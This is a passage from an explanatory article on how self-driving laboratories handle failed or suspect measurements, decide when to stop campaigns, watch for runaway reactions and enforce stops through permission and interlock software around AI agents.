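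A retry can rescue the measurement if the fault is passing. If each attempt fails independently with probability q, the chance that the first attempt and k retries all fail is

P(no result) = q^(k+1)

If each attempt fails independently with probability q = 0.1, the chance that the first attempt and two retries all fail is one in 1,000. If the fault is lasting, every attempt fails, and retrying only uses up time and sample. Retrying also doesn't help with a wrong reading that arrives without an error message. The repaired droplet program combined retries with leaving the result out.

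Wakabayashi, Otsuka and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian optimization with experimental failure for high-throughput materials growth*, proposed entering the worst value measured so far. If higher results are better,

y(failed) = min(y₁, …, yₙ)

taken over the successful measurements. The optimiser learns to avoid the area, but the penalty is never more extreme than a real result. In the simplified droplet example, where a high angle is bad, the rule would enter 73° at 60 per cent ethanol instead of 180°. The planner would then try 40 per cent next, whereas the false 180° sent it back to 10 per cent.

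Wakabayashi and colleagues used the worst-value rule while growing thin films of a metallic oxide, SrRuO₃. They judged each film by a resistivity ratio that rises with its purity. In one of the first five attempts the oxide did not form, so they entered 13.1, the lowest ratio among the other four. After 35 runs the best ratio had risen from 33.4 to 80.1, a record for films stretched in this way. This shows that the rule can work, but they did not grow a second series without it to measure how much it helped. They did compare it with fixed penalties in simulations. Early in the search, the best fixed penalty was 0 for one test function and −1 for the other, which nobody could have known beforehand. The worst-value rule started quickly on both.

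Its weakness is that the penalty spreads to neighbouring recipes, which may include the best one. Tian, Zuniga and colleagues observe in *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* that the best design typically lies on the boundary between designs that work and designs that do not.

A more elaborate approach keeps the two questions apart. One model predicts how good a result would be, and a second, a classifier, predicts whether the experiment would work at all. In the simplest version, the optimiser multiplies them:

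score = (usual acquisition score) × P(experiment works)

Another version excludes any recipe whose chance of working is below a threshold. Hickman and colleagues tested both versions, along with a rule that replaces a failed result with the surrogate model's prediction. The table gives their results for one continuous test function and two searches based on real chemistry. The first search looked for a suitable solar-cell material among 1,276 perovskites, a family of crystals, and the second looked for the best of 270 possible drug molecules.

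| Rule for failures | Experiments that failed, test function | Perovskites tried before success | Drug molecules tried before the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 83% | 8.9% | 7.6% |
| Enter the worst value | 3% | 4.2% | 11.9% |
| Enter the model's prediction | 82% | 5.8% | 12.8% |
| Multiply by the chance of working | 11% | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| Exclude if the chance is below half | 9% | 4.1% | 10.9% |
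| Choose at random | 28% | 13.6% | 50.4% |

No rule for handling failures works best on every problem. Leaving failures out did very badly on the continuous function but did best on the drug molecules, where the software never tried the same molecule twice and relatively few failed. The drug results are also less reliable, because chemists had tried only 96 of the 270 molecules and a model supplied the results for the rest.

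Hickman and colleagues estimate that the threshold rule avoided about 180 failed perovskite experiments compared with ignoring failures, which looks too high. Ignoring failures took about 114 experiments, of which 87 per cent failed, and the threshold rule took about 52, of which 75 per cent failed, so the rule avoided closer to 60 failures.

The classifier needs failures to learn from, and Wakabayashi and colleagues found that adding a classifier could slow the search. The review *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) warns that it also makes the search more conservative, particularly when good conditions lie close to a failure boundary. A classifier also attributes every failure to the recipe. If a backlight slips while the robot is testing the best mixtures, the classifier will learn that those mixtures don't work.

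The last approach is for results that look like ordinary numbers but may be badly wrong. A standard Gaussian process assumes that measurement errors follow a normal distribution, in which large errors are almost impossible, so the model bends its curve to fit them. Martinez-Cantin, Tee and McCourt (2017), in *Practical Bayesian optimization in the presence of outliers*, replaced this with a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails:

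p(error) ∝ [1 + error² ÷ (νσ²)]^(−(ν+1)/2)

where σ sets the typical size of an error and a smaller ν makes large errors more plausible. For an error of 10σ, a normal distribution gives a density about 10⁻²² times its peak. With ν = 4, the Student-t gives about one 3,400th of its peak, so the model can accept that the measurement was bad and leave the curve alone.

Their program uses this model as a filter. After ten or so experiments, it fits the Student-t version, sets aside points far from the curve, and fits an ordinary Gaussian process to the rest to choose the next experiment. It keeps the excluded points and rechecks every point as new data arrive. On simulated functions with 10 or 20 per cent of results corrupted, this method performed about as well as if no data had been corrupted, while the standard method got stuck.

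The filter works only if at least half of the data are sound, and VERID's eight channels would not have met that condition. If it wrongly removes the newest result, the optimiser tends to request the same experiment again. In a simulation of a walking robot, the filter also removed some genuine falls because they did not fit the smooth curve, and it might remove a discovery for the same reason. The program can restore a removed point later, but only if further experiments nearby support it, and the optimiser has less reason to run those experiments once the point is gone.

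The tests behind these rules cover fairly simple kinds of failure. Hickman and colleagues assumed that a given recipe either always works or never does, and that measurements have no noise. Martinez-Cantin and colleagues mostly corrupted results at random, whereas instrument faults tend to come in clusters. A real laboratory often won't know at first which kind of failure it has. It can store the raw reading, a failure status and the suspected cause in separate fields, without inventing a value, so that the program can apply a different rule once someone finds the cause.

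### Experiments that look for surprises

In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, a strange but mediocre reading does not attract further experiments, because the model's uncertainty usually ignores the measured values. Someone who hopes for discoveries may want the opposite, a program that returns to wherever its predictions were most wrong. A simple measure is

surprise = |measured − predicted| ÷ predicted standard deviation

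If the model predicted a yield of 60 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points, a result of 95 per cent has a surprise of 7, meaning it is 7 standard deviations from the prediction.

A program that seeks out large prediction errors may get them from a broken sensor, which produces them more dependably than nature does. A flickering lamp stays unpredictable no matter how often the robot measures it, so the program could use all its measurements on it. Researchers who study curiosity in learning agents call this the noisy-TV problem, after an agent that never stops watching a screen of static.

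One remedy is to favour conditions where the model's errors shrink as data accumulate. Three visits to a real effect might give errors of 10, 4 and 1 points as the model learns, while the flickering lamp might give 10, 9 and 11. But a constant offset is also easy to learn, so a miscalibrated detector would also pass this test. Removing the offset still requires a control sample or a second method.

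Delley and colleagues make use of this weakness. Their agent learns from the gap between expected and observed results, and it learns mostly about the equipment. In one series of tests, an agent had to work out the composition of dye mixtures from camera images without seeing the answers. By examining where its own curves fit poorly, it found that concentrated dye saturated the camera and that nearly empty wells let air bubbles into the tips. It wrote down safe limits for the next agent.

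The agent without these notes had an error score of 307, and the one that inherited them scored 58. This is weak evidence that the notes helped, because the mixtures were different and each agent ran only once. Agents that had to plan everything in a single step did slightly worse with notes (162) than without (142).

Looking for surprises in the equipment is fairly safe before a campaign, because the laboratory wants to find broken sensors then. During a campaign, the program needs the control results to decide which surprises to pursue. In the aptamer project, for example, the team had included HER2, a protein abundant on some breast cancer cells, as a check for stickiness. One strand that failed to bind myoglobin in the second round bound HER2 but not the other proteins, so the agents used it as a starting point. In the third round, 5.1 per cent of the HER2 designs were selective hits,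 3.8 times the earlier rate.

Those hits remain candidates because no second method has confirmed them and none of the 24 HER2 strands based on published work had bound. But a program that scored each strand only against its intended target would have recorded the first hit as a failure.

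## Rules for deciding when to stop

Even a program that handles every strange reading sensibly needs a rule for when to stop experimenting. A laboratory might stop because further experiments are not worth their cost, because it can no longer trust the data, or because something may be dangerous.

Each reason calls for a different kind of stop. If a campaign is no longer worth continuing, the laboratory can end it, as the Argonne team did with a measuring method that had become too expensive. If the data are in doubt, a pause is better, because the samples and earlier results may still be good. With a drifting detector, for example, it is reasonable to wait for ten more readings. A hazard, such as a reactor that is heating up, requires putting the equipment in a safe state immediately, often before anyone knows the cause.

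### Weighing a needless stop against harm

Let h be the probability that continuing will cause harm, H the loss if it does, and S the loss from stopping when nothing was wrong. Continuing costs h × H on average, and stopping costs (1 − h) × S. The laboratory should stop when the first figure is larger, which means when

h > S ÷ (S + H)

Suppose a needless stop wastes $500 of time and materials, and wrongly continuing would ruin a $50,000 instrument. Stopping is cheaper on average when the chance of a real fault is above 500 ÷ 50,500, or about 1 per cent. The laboratory should therefore stop even if that chance is only 2 per cent, since continuing would cost $1,000 on average and stopping $490.

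It is hard to estimate h, even from a long record. If the true risk were 3 per cent per run, a laboratory would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 100 runs without harm (0.97¹⁰⁰). A laboratory with that record therefore cannot assume that its risk is well under 1 per cent, or tell from the record alone which side of the threshold it is on.

An agent's own confidence may be no more reliable. In the heat-flow tests, Claude Opus 5.5 gave ranges that were supposed to have a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value, but only 62 per cent did when the simulator was flawed. Taken at face value, the stated confidence implied a 5 per cent chance of error instead of 38. With a threshold of 10 per cent, an agent following the rule would have continued when it should have stopped.

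When estimates of h disagree, the laboratory should apply the rule to their average. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 5 per cent, the average is 2.55 per cent, and the laboratory should stop. Stopping immediately costs about $487 on average. If a control sample could reveal the true risk, the laboratory would continue at 0.1 per cent, at an average cost of $50, and stop at 5 per cent, at an average cost of $475. The average over the two cases is about $262, so the control is worth running if it costs less than about $225.

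Even a correct alarm usually doesn't mean that the result is spoiled. If one run in 100 has bubbles, about a quarter of the bubble classifier's alarms are real. Fewer than one bubble in ten appreciably affects the result, so an alarm means at most a 2.6 per cent chance of a spoiled result. Stopping makes sense only if a spoiled result would be at least 37 times as bad as a needless stop.

The rule is least useful for rare, severe harm. If H were $10 million, the threshold would be one in 20,000, and a laboratory would need about 60,000 harmless runs to be 95 per cent confident that its risk was below that threshold. For such hazards, relying on a fixed limit on temperature or pressure is safer than relying on an estimate of h.

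### When more experiments are not worth their cost

Many campaigns end after a set number of experiments, or after a set number without a new best result. Both rules are easy to apply, but neither accounts for what another experiment might gain. The human-directed campaign that Möller and colleagues used for comparison reached a yield of 63.9 per cent in its tenth experiment, did not improve on it until the twenty-ninth, and finished at 70.9 per cent. A rule of stopping after 15 experiments without improvement would have ended the campaign at the twenty-fifth, with a yield of 63.9 per cent.

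Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, compare the likely gain with the price. Their rule stops the campaign when no untried condition has an expected improvement greater than its cost. For a search that maximises yield, the expected improvement at a condition x is

EI(x) = average of max(0, yield at x − best yield so far)

where the average covers all the yields that the surrogate model considers possible. If the model predicts a mean μ with standard deviation σ, this becomes

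EI = σ × [z·Φ(z) + φ(z)], with z = (μ − best) ÷ σ

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z and Φ the area to its left. A condition can have a useful expected improvement even when its predicted yield is below the current best, provided that the prediction is uncertain enough.

In the temperature example from the beginning, the best measured yield is 60 per cent, and the model predicts 59 per cent at 80 °C with a standard deviation of 6 points. The expected improvement there is about 1.9 points. If each extra point is worth $20, the experiment is worth about $38. The laboratory should run it if it costs $30 and stop if it costs $50.

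Some conditions cost more to test than others, so a cheap experiment may still be worth running when expensive ones no longer are. Xie and colleagues proved that their rule, paired with either of two suitable methods for choosing experiments, does no worse on average than stopping after the first experiment. That guarantee is modest, but in their tests on artificial functions and on tuning machine-learning models, the rule usually matched or beat the alternatives.

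The guarantee also assumes that the surrogate model is right, and the basic setting treats each measurement as exact. The next table shows what happens in the temperature example if the software enters the wrong yield at 70 °C. The last column shows a different type of rule, which stops when the model gives a high enough probability that little improvement remains.

| Yield entered at 70 °C | Best yield on record | Largest expected improvement | Most optimistic untried yield, minus the best |
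|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (true) | 60% | 1.9 points, at 80 °C | 11 points |
| 0% (false) | 40% | 10 points, at 120 °C | 38 points |
| 95% (false) | 95% | 0.3 points, at 80 °C | 4.5 points |

The false zero makes more experiments look worthwhile, so the laboratory wastes money but keeps collecting data. The false 95 per cent is more harmful because it makes further work look pointless. At $20 a point, the best remaining experiment appears to be worth about $6, so the campaign ends with the false reading as its result. A laboratory should therefore repeat its best result and run a control sample before it accepts a recommendation to stop.

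Failed measurements can also weaken the case for stopping. At the end of the droplet campaign, the agent concluded that water, ethanol and SDS probably could not produce a contact angle of 65°, and advised repeat measurements and a change of ingredients. It may be right, since the best angle was 67.8°. But two measurements at 30 to 36 per cent ethanol, close to the best mixtures found by then, had returned no angle because the backlight had shifted, so the agent had less evidence about that region than it should have had.

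### Stopping on the model's own uncertainty

The last column of the table compares the highest plausible yield from an untried condition, taken as the model's prediction plus two standard deviations, with the best yield so far. A laboratory might stop when this gap falls below 5 points. Xie and colleagues describe several rules of this kind, including one that stops when the probability that the remaining gap is below a chosen size reaches a chosen level. They found that such rules often lead to too many experiments when experiments are expensive, because the rules are based only on the quality of the final answer.

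When a faulty instrument gives the false reading of 95 per cent, the gap is 4.5 points, so the rule stops the campaign. The model's uncertainty near that reading is low because a false reading reduces it as much as a true one would. Low uncertainty can show that the search has covered the range of conditions, but not that the instrument was working.

High uncertainty is also a poor reason to pause, because every campaign begins with it and the optimiser selects experiments with uncertain outcomes when it explores. The laboratory still needs control samples to detect a fault.

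### Adding up small errors

Suppose a laboratory regularly measures a control sample. The correct value is 50, and normal readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5. The simplest rule is to stop the work if a reading is more than three standard deviations from 50, which means below 35 or above 65. This rule detects a large error quickly but can miss a small, lasting one for a long time.

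A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations. The software first converts each reading into standard deviations from the correct value, y = (reading − 50) ÷ 5. It then updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + y − k)

The allowance k makes the total drift back towards zero while the instrument is working properly. It is usually half the shift the laboratory wants to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. The alarm goes off when the total passes a limit, often 5. A second total, with the sign of y reversed, detects readings that are too low.

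The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example of 15 simulated readings in which the true average rises from 50 to about 56.5 after the seventh reading.

| Reading number | Reading | y | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

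The total passes 5 at the twelfth reading, the fifth after the shift. None of the 15 readings comes near 65, so the three-standard-deviation rule never raises an alarm.

The chapter also compares the average number of readings each rule takes to raise an alarm. The first row gives the average time between false alarms.

| True shift, in standard deviations | Three-standard-deviation rule | CUSUM | CUSUM with a head start |
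|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the simpler rule and gives fewer false alarms. The simpler rule is slightly faster for very large shifts, so laboratories often use both. When the CUSUM is restarted after a repair, the head start sets the total to half the limit instead of zero, so the alarm comes sooner if the repair has failed.

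These averages are numbers of control readings, not experiments. If a laboratory runs one control after every ten experiments, a shift of one standard deviation will affect about 100 experiments before the alarm. The figures hold only if readings are independent and the laboratory knows their normal average and scatter. If the room warms every afternoon, neighbouring readings will be wrong in the same direction and false alarms will be more common.

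The chart doesn't reliably show when the fault began. In the example, the total was last zero at the first reading, so a laboratory that discarded every later reading would throw out six sound ones. It would be better to mark all the later readings as doubtful and remeasure some of the stored samples.

Charting the campaign's own yields would not work, because the optimiser keeps changing the conditions and is meant to raise the average. Software could chart the differences between predicted and measured yields instead, but an alarm might then mean that the model, rather than the instrument, was wrong.

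### How clinical laboratories reject a batch

Hospital laboratories face the same problem on a larger scale when they use control samples, measured alongside patients' samples, to decide whether to release results. WHO's *Westgard Multirule System*, a training sheet, advises a laboratory with only one control to withhold results whenever the control is more than two standard deviations from its mean. It adds that 4.5 per cent of correct values fall outside that range, so the laboratory will reject some good batches.

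Checking more control measurements in each batch causes more false alarms. According to Westgard, in *"Westgard Rules" and Multirules*, limits of two standard deviations falsely reject 9 per cent of good batches with two control measurements and almost 18 per cent with four. Limits of three standard deviations falsely reject only about 1 per cent but miss more real errors. Westgard's solution, first published in 1981, combines several rules that each have a low rate of false alarms.

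| What the controls show | Response | Chance with a sound instrument |
|---|---|---|
| One value beyond 2 standard deviations | Check the other rules | 4.6% |
| One value beyond 3 | Reject | 0.3% |
| Two in a row beyond 2, on the same side | Reject | 0.1% |
| One above +2 and another below −2 in the same batch | Reject | 0.1% |
| Four in a row beyond 1, on the same side | Reject | 0.1% |
| Ten in a row on the same side of the average | Reject | 0.2% |

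The last column assumes normally distributed, independent errors and applies to a single value or to one set of the stated size. The rules can also help identify the cause. Values far from the mean on opposite sides suggest that the scatter has grown, while a string of values on one side suggests a shift in calibration.

In the original version, a value beyond two standard deviations was only a warning that told staff to check the other rules. This saved work when people read the charts by hand. Westgard notes that a computer can apply every rejection rule each time, which makes the warning unnecessary. He also suggests choosing rules for each test that detect at least 90 per cent of medically important errors and reject no more than 5 per cent of good batches. For a very precise instrument, a single rule may be enough.

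A self-driving laboratory that works in batches could adopt this system with little change. The Liverpool robot carried samples in groups of 16, so two controls would have taken up an eighth of each batch. The most important step is to hold back the results from the optimiser until the controls pass. Once the optimiser has used a bad batch to choose the next one, rejecting the bad batch also means discarding those choices.

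One of the two controls should be near the top of the instrument's range. At Liverpool, two controls with moderate values would have passed every rule in the table even though the detector was saturated.

### Five zero yields in a row

The flow-chemistry campaign had no regular control samples and relied instead on its rule of halting after five zero-yield or no-peak results in a row. The number came from the operator, who had suggested stopping after "5 or 6 experiments in a row".

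Whether five zeros in a row are suspicious depends on how often the chemistry gives a true zero. If each experiment has the same probability p of a zero and the results are independent, any particular five are all zeros with probability p⁵. The agent's final record has 2 zeros in 23 experiments, so p is about 0.087 and p⁵ is about one in 200,000. A run of five could start at any of 19 places in a campaign of 23 experiments, which raises the chance of at least one such run to about one in 11,500. If true zeros are that rare, five in a row would be strong evidence of a fault.

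In the human-directed campaign, 27 of 50 experiments gave zero, so p is 0.54 and p⁵ is about 4.6 per cent. To find the chance of at least one such run within n experiments, let Q(n) be the chance of having had none. Then

Q(n) = Q(n − 1) − (1 − p) × p⁵ × Q(n − 6)

with Q(0) to Q(4) equal to 1 and Q(5) equal to 1 − p⁵. The subtracted term is the chance that the first run of five ends exactly at experiment n, which requires a non-zero result just before it. For 50 experiments, Q is about 0.32, so the chance of at least one run is about 68 per cent. The same rule that would almost never stop the agent's campaign by mistake would probably stop the human-directed one, even with a perfect instrument.

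The independence assumption is doubtful because an optimiser often tests similar conditions one after another. If zeros were as common overall as in the agent's campaign, but half of them were followed by another zero, the chance of five zeros in a row within 23 experiments would rise from one in 11,500 to about one in 20.

The rule can also miss a real fault, and apparently did in this campaign. During an overnight run, the program planned eight measurements. The first gave the campaign's best yield, 58.8 per cent, but the analysis of the second crashed with an unfamiliar error. The program stopped, and the robot sat idle until the next morning. The agent advised against an immediate retry and recommended checking the instrument logs. The operator later told it to treat the crash as another temporary NMR failure, retry up to three times and then carry on.

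The retry gave 54.5 per cent, which seemed to justify the decision. The next four results were 0, 0, 45.8 and 0, and then a run failed before analysis. A technician later advised discarding everything from the crashed run onwards. Möller and colleagues don't give the cause, but the name of the next robot campaign refers to refilled stocks, so a reagent may have run low. The stopping rule required five zeros in a row, and the longest streak was two. If a fault turns half of all results into zeros, the rule takes 62 experiments on average to stop the campaign.

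A cumulative sum does better with an intermittent fault, because one good result doesn't erase the earlier evidence. It also works with yes-or-no data, which the ISO standard described in iTeh's *Control charts* covers along with measurements. For example, the program could add 3 points for each zero and subtract 1 for any other yield, keep the total from falling below 0, and pause when it reaches 8. The 3-to-1 ratio is based on zeros making up 2 in 23 results normally and half of results during a fault. Each zero then adds ln(0.5 ÷ 0.087), or 1.75, units of evidence for a fault, and any other result subtracts ln(0.913 ÷ 0.5), or 0.60.

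| Experiment | Yield | Zeros in a row | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 1 | 3 |
| 21 | 58.8% | 0 | 2 |
| 22 | 54.5% | 0 | 1 |
| 23 | 0% | 1 | 4 |
| 24 | 0% | 2 | 7 |
| 25 | 45.8% | 0 | 6 |
| 26 | 0% | 1 | 9 |

This rule would have paused the campaign after experiment 26. Assuming independent results, it would raise a false alarm about once in 470 experiments at the normal zero rate, and would take about 8 experiments on average to detect a fault that made half the results zero. The limit of 8 was chosen with hindsight, so the example illustrates the method but is not a fair test of it. At the human-directed campaign's zero rate, the points would reach 8 after about seven experiments even without a fault.

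To use either rule, a laboratory must know its normal zero rate, and one exploring new chemistry usually doesn't. After two zeros in a row, the robot could instead repeat the best recipe so far, which would take about an hour in the flow-chemistry campaign. If a recipe that had given 58.8 per cent now gave zero, the equipment or the stocks would be the likely cause. A good result would make a lasting fault less likely, though the check could miss an intermittent one. In a campaign with many true zeros, the robot would have to use this check sparingly.

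### Keeping the search within safe conditions

Waiting for several bad results is unacceptable when a single one could injure someone. Safe Bayesian optimisation tries to avoid dangerous experiments. Its best-known method, SafeOpt (Sui and colleagues, 2015), starts with a few conditions already known to be safe. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, explain how it expands that set.

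The surrogate model gives a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ for each untried condition. If safety requires some measured quantity to stay above a limit, the optimiser may test a condition only when

μ − β × σ ≥ limit

where β sets the margin of caution. Each safe result reduces the uncertainty nearby, so more conditions pass the test and the permitted region grows. When the danger is a quantity that gets too high, such as temperature, the program requires μ + β × σ to stay below the limit.

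The method is mathematically guaranteed, with a high probability chosen in advance, never to test an unsafe condition, but only if β is large enough. Fiedler and colleagues report that, as far as they know, all earlier implementations replaced the theoretically correct value with a rule of thumb, usually β = 2, and so lost the guarantee. In their simulations, using such a rule of thumb could lead to unsafe experiments.

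Calculating a correct β requires an upper bound on the unknown function's norm, which reflects how large and irregular the function is. Engineers have no established way to derive this bound from what they know about a machine or a reaction. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proposes a method that deliberately overestimates the norm from the data, and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. Engineers then don't have to guess the bound, but the estimate still depends on the measurements.

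LoSBO, a method from Fiedler and colleagues, requires only upper limits on how steeply the measured quantity can change and on the measurement error. Suppose a reactor must stay below 120 °C. At a feed rate of 2 millilitres a minute, its measured peak was 100 °C. The thermometer is accurate to within 2 °C, and the peak can rise by at most 10 °C for each extra millilitre a minute. The robot may then raise the feed rate by up to (120 − 100 − 2) ÷ 10, or 1.8 millilitres a minute.

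Engineers can discuss these assumptions more easily than a function norm, but the guarantee still fails if either is wrong. If the thermometer reads 10 °C too low, the first peak was really 110 °C, and the permitted increase could take the reactor to 128 °C. If a second reaction starts at a higher temperature, as happened at T2 Laboratories, the peak may rise far more steeply than the limit allows. Fiedler and colleagues tested LoSBO on artificial functions, where they could ensure that the assumptions held. A laboratory would need evidence for both limits, and a separate sensor to shut down the reactor if either was wrong.

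### Recognising a runaway reaction

SafeOpt and similar algorithms choose conditions before an experiment and do nothing once it has begun. A reaction that gives off heat needs monitoring throughout, because it can run away. Warming speeds up the reaction, which releases more heat, and if cooling cannot keep up, the temperature climbs faster and faster.

A simple alarm at a fixed temperature may come late. In 1986 Hub and Jones proposed a criterion based on how the temperature is changing. It compares the reactor temperature T with the temperature Tj of the jacket, the layer of liquid around the reactor that heats or cools it. The alarm sounds when both of these hold:

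d²T/dt² > 0 and d(T − Tj)/dt > 0

The second derivative of T is positive when the reactor is warming faster each minute. The other condition requires T − Tj, the difference between the reactor and jacket temperatures, to be increasing, which helps exclude ordinary heating. When a robot deliberately warms a reactor, the jacket heats up first, so T − Tj falls at the start.

Suppose the reactor reads 70.0, 70.5, 71.2 and 72.2 °C at one-minute intervals while the jacket stays at 60 °C. The rises are 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 °C, each larger than the last, and the gap to the jacket is widening. Both conditions hold at the third reading, when the reactor is only 1.2 °C warmer than at the start.

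Measurement noise makes the criterion harder to use. To estimate the second derivative, the software computes T₃ − 2T₂ + T₁ from three readings and divides by the square of the time between them. If the readings are one minute apart and each has a random error of 0.1 °C, the estimate has an error of √6 × 0.1, or about 0.24 °C per minute squared. The real values in the example are 0.2 and 0.3, so noise could easily hide them or cause a false alarm. Taking readings every ten seconds makes the error 36 times larger unless the software smooths the data, and smoothing takes time.

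A few minutes can decide the outcome. Suppose the cooling fails at 80 °C, when the reaction is heating itself by 2 °C a minute, and that this rate doubles with every further 10 °C. If little of the starting material is used up, the reactor reaches 90 °C after 3.6 minutes, and the calculated temperature rises without limit as the time approaches 7.2 minutes. A real reaction would end when its ingredients ran out or the vessel burst.

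Suppose someone restores the cooling at full strength, with a jacket at 20 °C that removes 0.05 °C a minute for each degree the reactor is hotter than the jacket. At 80 °C, the jacket removes 3.0 °C a minute and the reaction adds 2.0, so the reactor cools. At 90 °C, the jacket removes 3.5 and the reaction adds 4.0, so the temperature keeps rising. Without cooling, the reactor heats from 80 °C to 90 °C in less than four minutes, and by then restoring the cooling is no longer enough.

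The thermometer adds its own delay. If it takes about a minute to respond and the reactor is warming steadily at 4 °C a minute, the reading is about 4 °C too low. An agent that spends another minute interpreting the trend, or messages a person who needs ten minutes to arrive, may use up the remaining time. A laboratory should therefore let simple control equipment respond as soon as the criterion is met, and ask the agent to explain afterwards.

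A reaction can continue after the agent halts the experiment program. If the robot is adding a reagent slowly, stopping the feed limits how much can react, but any reagent that has already built up in the reactor will still react. If everything is in the vessel from the start, only cooling, dilution or a chemical that stops the reaction will help, and stirring usually has to continue so that the cooling reaches the whole mixture.

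The criterion also relies on a working thermometer in the right place. A probe that has slipped out of the liquid may show a steady temperature while the reaction runs away, so neither condition would be met. A separate pressure sensor or a second thermometer can detect this. Since a needless shutdown usually wastes one batch, the laboratory should shut down as soon as either sensor indicates danger.

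## How stops and handovers are built into laboratory systems

A stopping rule is useful only if something in the laboratory can enforce it when the agent is wrong, busy or disconnected. Laboratories usually give this job to a layer of ordinary software or hardware between the agent and the machines. A few teams have published records of such layers in operation, mostly about permissions and scheduling, with very little about danger.

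### The bridge on RoboChem-Flex

The agent in the five-day flow-chemistry campaign controlled the robot indirectly, by sending requests over the internet to RoBridge, a small program on the robot's own computer. Möller and colleagues describe the program in their supporting information. It keeps the robot in one of nine states, such as ready, running, stopping or maintenance, and accepts a request only if the current state allows it. An agent that tries to start a second campaign gets an error message with the current state and the step that would change it.

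One interlock deals with things a remote program cannot check, such as whether the vial in holder A1 is full. The agent proposes a layout of chemicals and vials, and RoBridge rejects obvious errors, such as two vials in one position or a mistyped chemical registry number. Before any campaign can start, a technician must log in at the robot's computer with a name and PIN, edit the layout until it matches the bench, and sign it. The signing window has no network connection, so nobody can approve a layout remotely.

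If the experiment program crashes, RoBridge restarts the campaign automatically unless the error is certain to recur, such as an impossible recipe or a programming mistake. The robot's own software already handles familiar device errors, and Möller and colleagues expect most of the remaining errors to be temporary, such as a lost connection. If the same type of error comes from the same device twice in a row, RoBridge stops restarting and waits for a person. It stores the count of repeated errors on disk, so restarting the server does not reset it.

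A limit of two faults in a row is sensible if passing faults rarely repeat. Suppose one fault in ten is lasting and always recurs, while a passing fault has a 2 per cent chance of recurring straight after a restart. When the same fault appears again, the chance that it is lasting rises from 10 per cent to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02), or about 85 per cent. But a successful run resets the count, so this rule would never alert a person to a loose cable that spoils every other run. The rule of five zero yields in a row had the same weakness.

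Only some of this machinery did any work during the campaign.

| Part of RoBridge | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Technician's signature on the vials | Used live, the day before the campaign began |
| Permitted light settings | Used live; the agent replaced a range of 0–100% with the five settings the lamp allows |
| Stopping a campaign on request | Used live, after the first run failed |
| Sorting faults and restarting | Tests with a mock robot and a dry run; no live restart described |
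| Calling a person after a repeated fault | No live case described |
| Pausing for a missing vial, then resuming | No live case described |

The live campaign also exposed a gap in the checks. RoBridge did not catch the mismatched NMR settings in the first run and sent them to the instrument, which rejected them. Before the agent could react, an older monitoring script submitted a second run with the same error, so the agent asked RoBridge to stop the campaign.

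The agent's own campaign program caused most of the other stops, including the pauses after broad NMR peaks and those when the optimiser took more than four minutes to respond. The agent could rewrite this program, as it did when the operator told it to retry the crashed analysis, so these pauses weren't interlocks.

RoBridge's stop command would make a poor emergency stop because it lets the current run finish and depends on the network. Near the end of the campaign, the platform became unreachable and one run never returned a result. A stop command sent then would presumably not have got through. The danger was small with 0.65 millilitres of reaction mixture, but a larger reactor would need a stop at the bench that works without the internet.

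RoBridge is also slow to report delays. By default, it flags a run as late only after five times the typical duration, which is three to five hours for runs that usually take 40 to 60 minutes. This avoids nuisance alerts about slow runs, but a separate device would have to detect overheating.

### An agent with approved limits

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, tested a system in which a person approves the limits of a campaign once and the agent then works within them. The instrument, at the University of Toronto, combined a liquid chromatograph with a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by the mass of their ions. People prepared a plate with 24 wells to test which of six oxidant systems, at four doses each, produced the largest amount of an orange dye, and four more wells as controls.

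The agent drafted the limits: the goal, the method, the wells it could use, the injection volume and the maximum number of injections. A researcher approved them and separately switched on the agent's permission to run the instrument. The agent then chose the order of the wells and interpreted each result. It submitted 13 wells during the longest period without a message from the researcher, which lasted almost eight and a half hours.

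The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's requests, all within the first 52 minutes.

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent kept repeating the same request | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher had not yet enabled execution | 1 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

The software blocked 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls in the main campaign, or 2.6 per cent. That percentage is hard to interpret because many calls only read files or analysed data, and the agent submitted only 31 injections. Only the refusal over execution stopped the agent from using the instrument without permission. The others prevented waste and scheduling conflicts. None of the 12 concerned a strange reading or a chemical hazard, and Liu and colleagues note that their checks do not assess whether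 an experiment is dangerous.

The chemists had added the same amount of acetanilide, an internal standard, to every well before filtering the liquid by hand into a new plate. Wells B2 and C4 showed no acetanilide peak, so the agent itself flagged them as possible failed transfers, and organic chemists agreed. Three wells with hydrogen peroxide had no detectable product either, but they did contain acetanilide, which shows that the sample had reached the instrument. The flow-chemistry campaign had no such standard to distinguish a failed reaction from a missing sample.

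For later simulations with the archived data, the team turned this check into a fixed instruction. If the acetanilide signal was below a set level, the agent had to retry the well once, then report it as unmeasurable and enter no value. The instruction would have prevented the false 180° readings in the droplet campaign.

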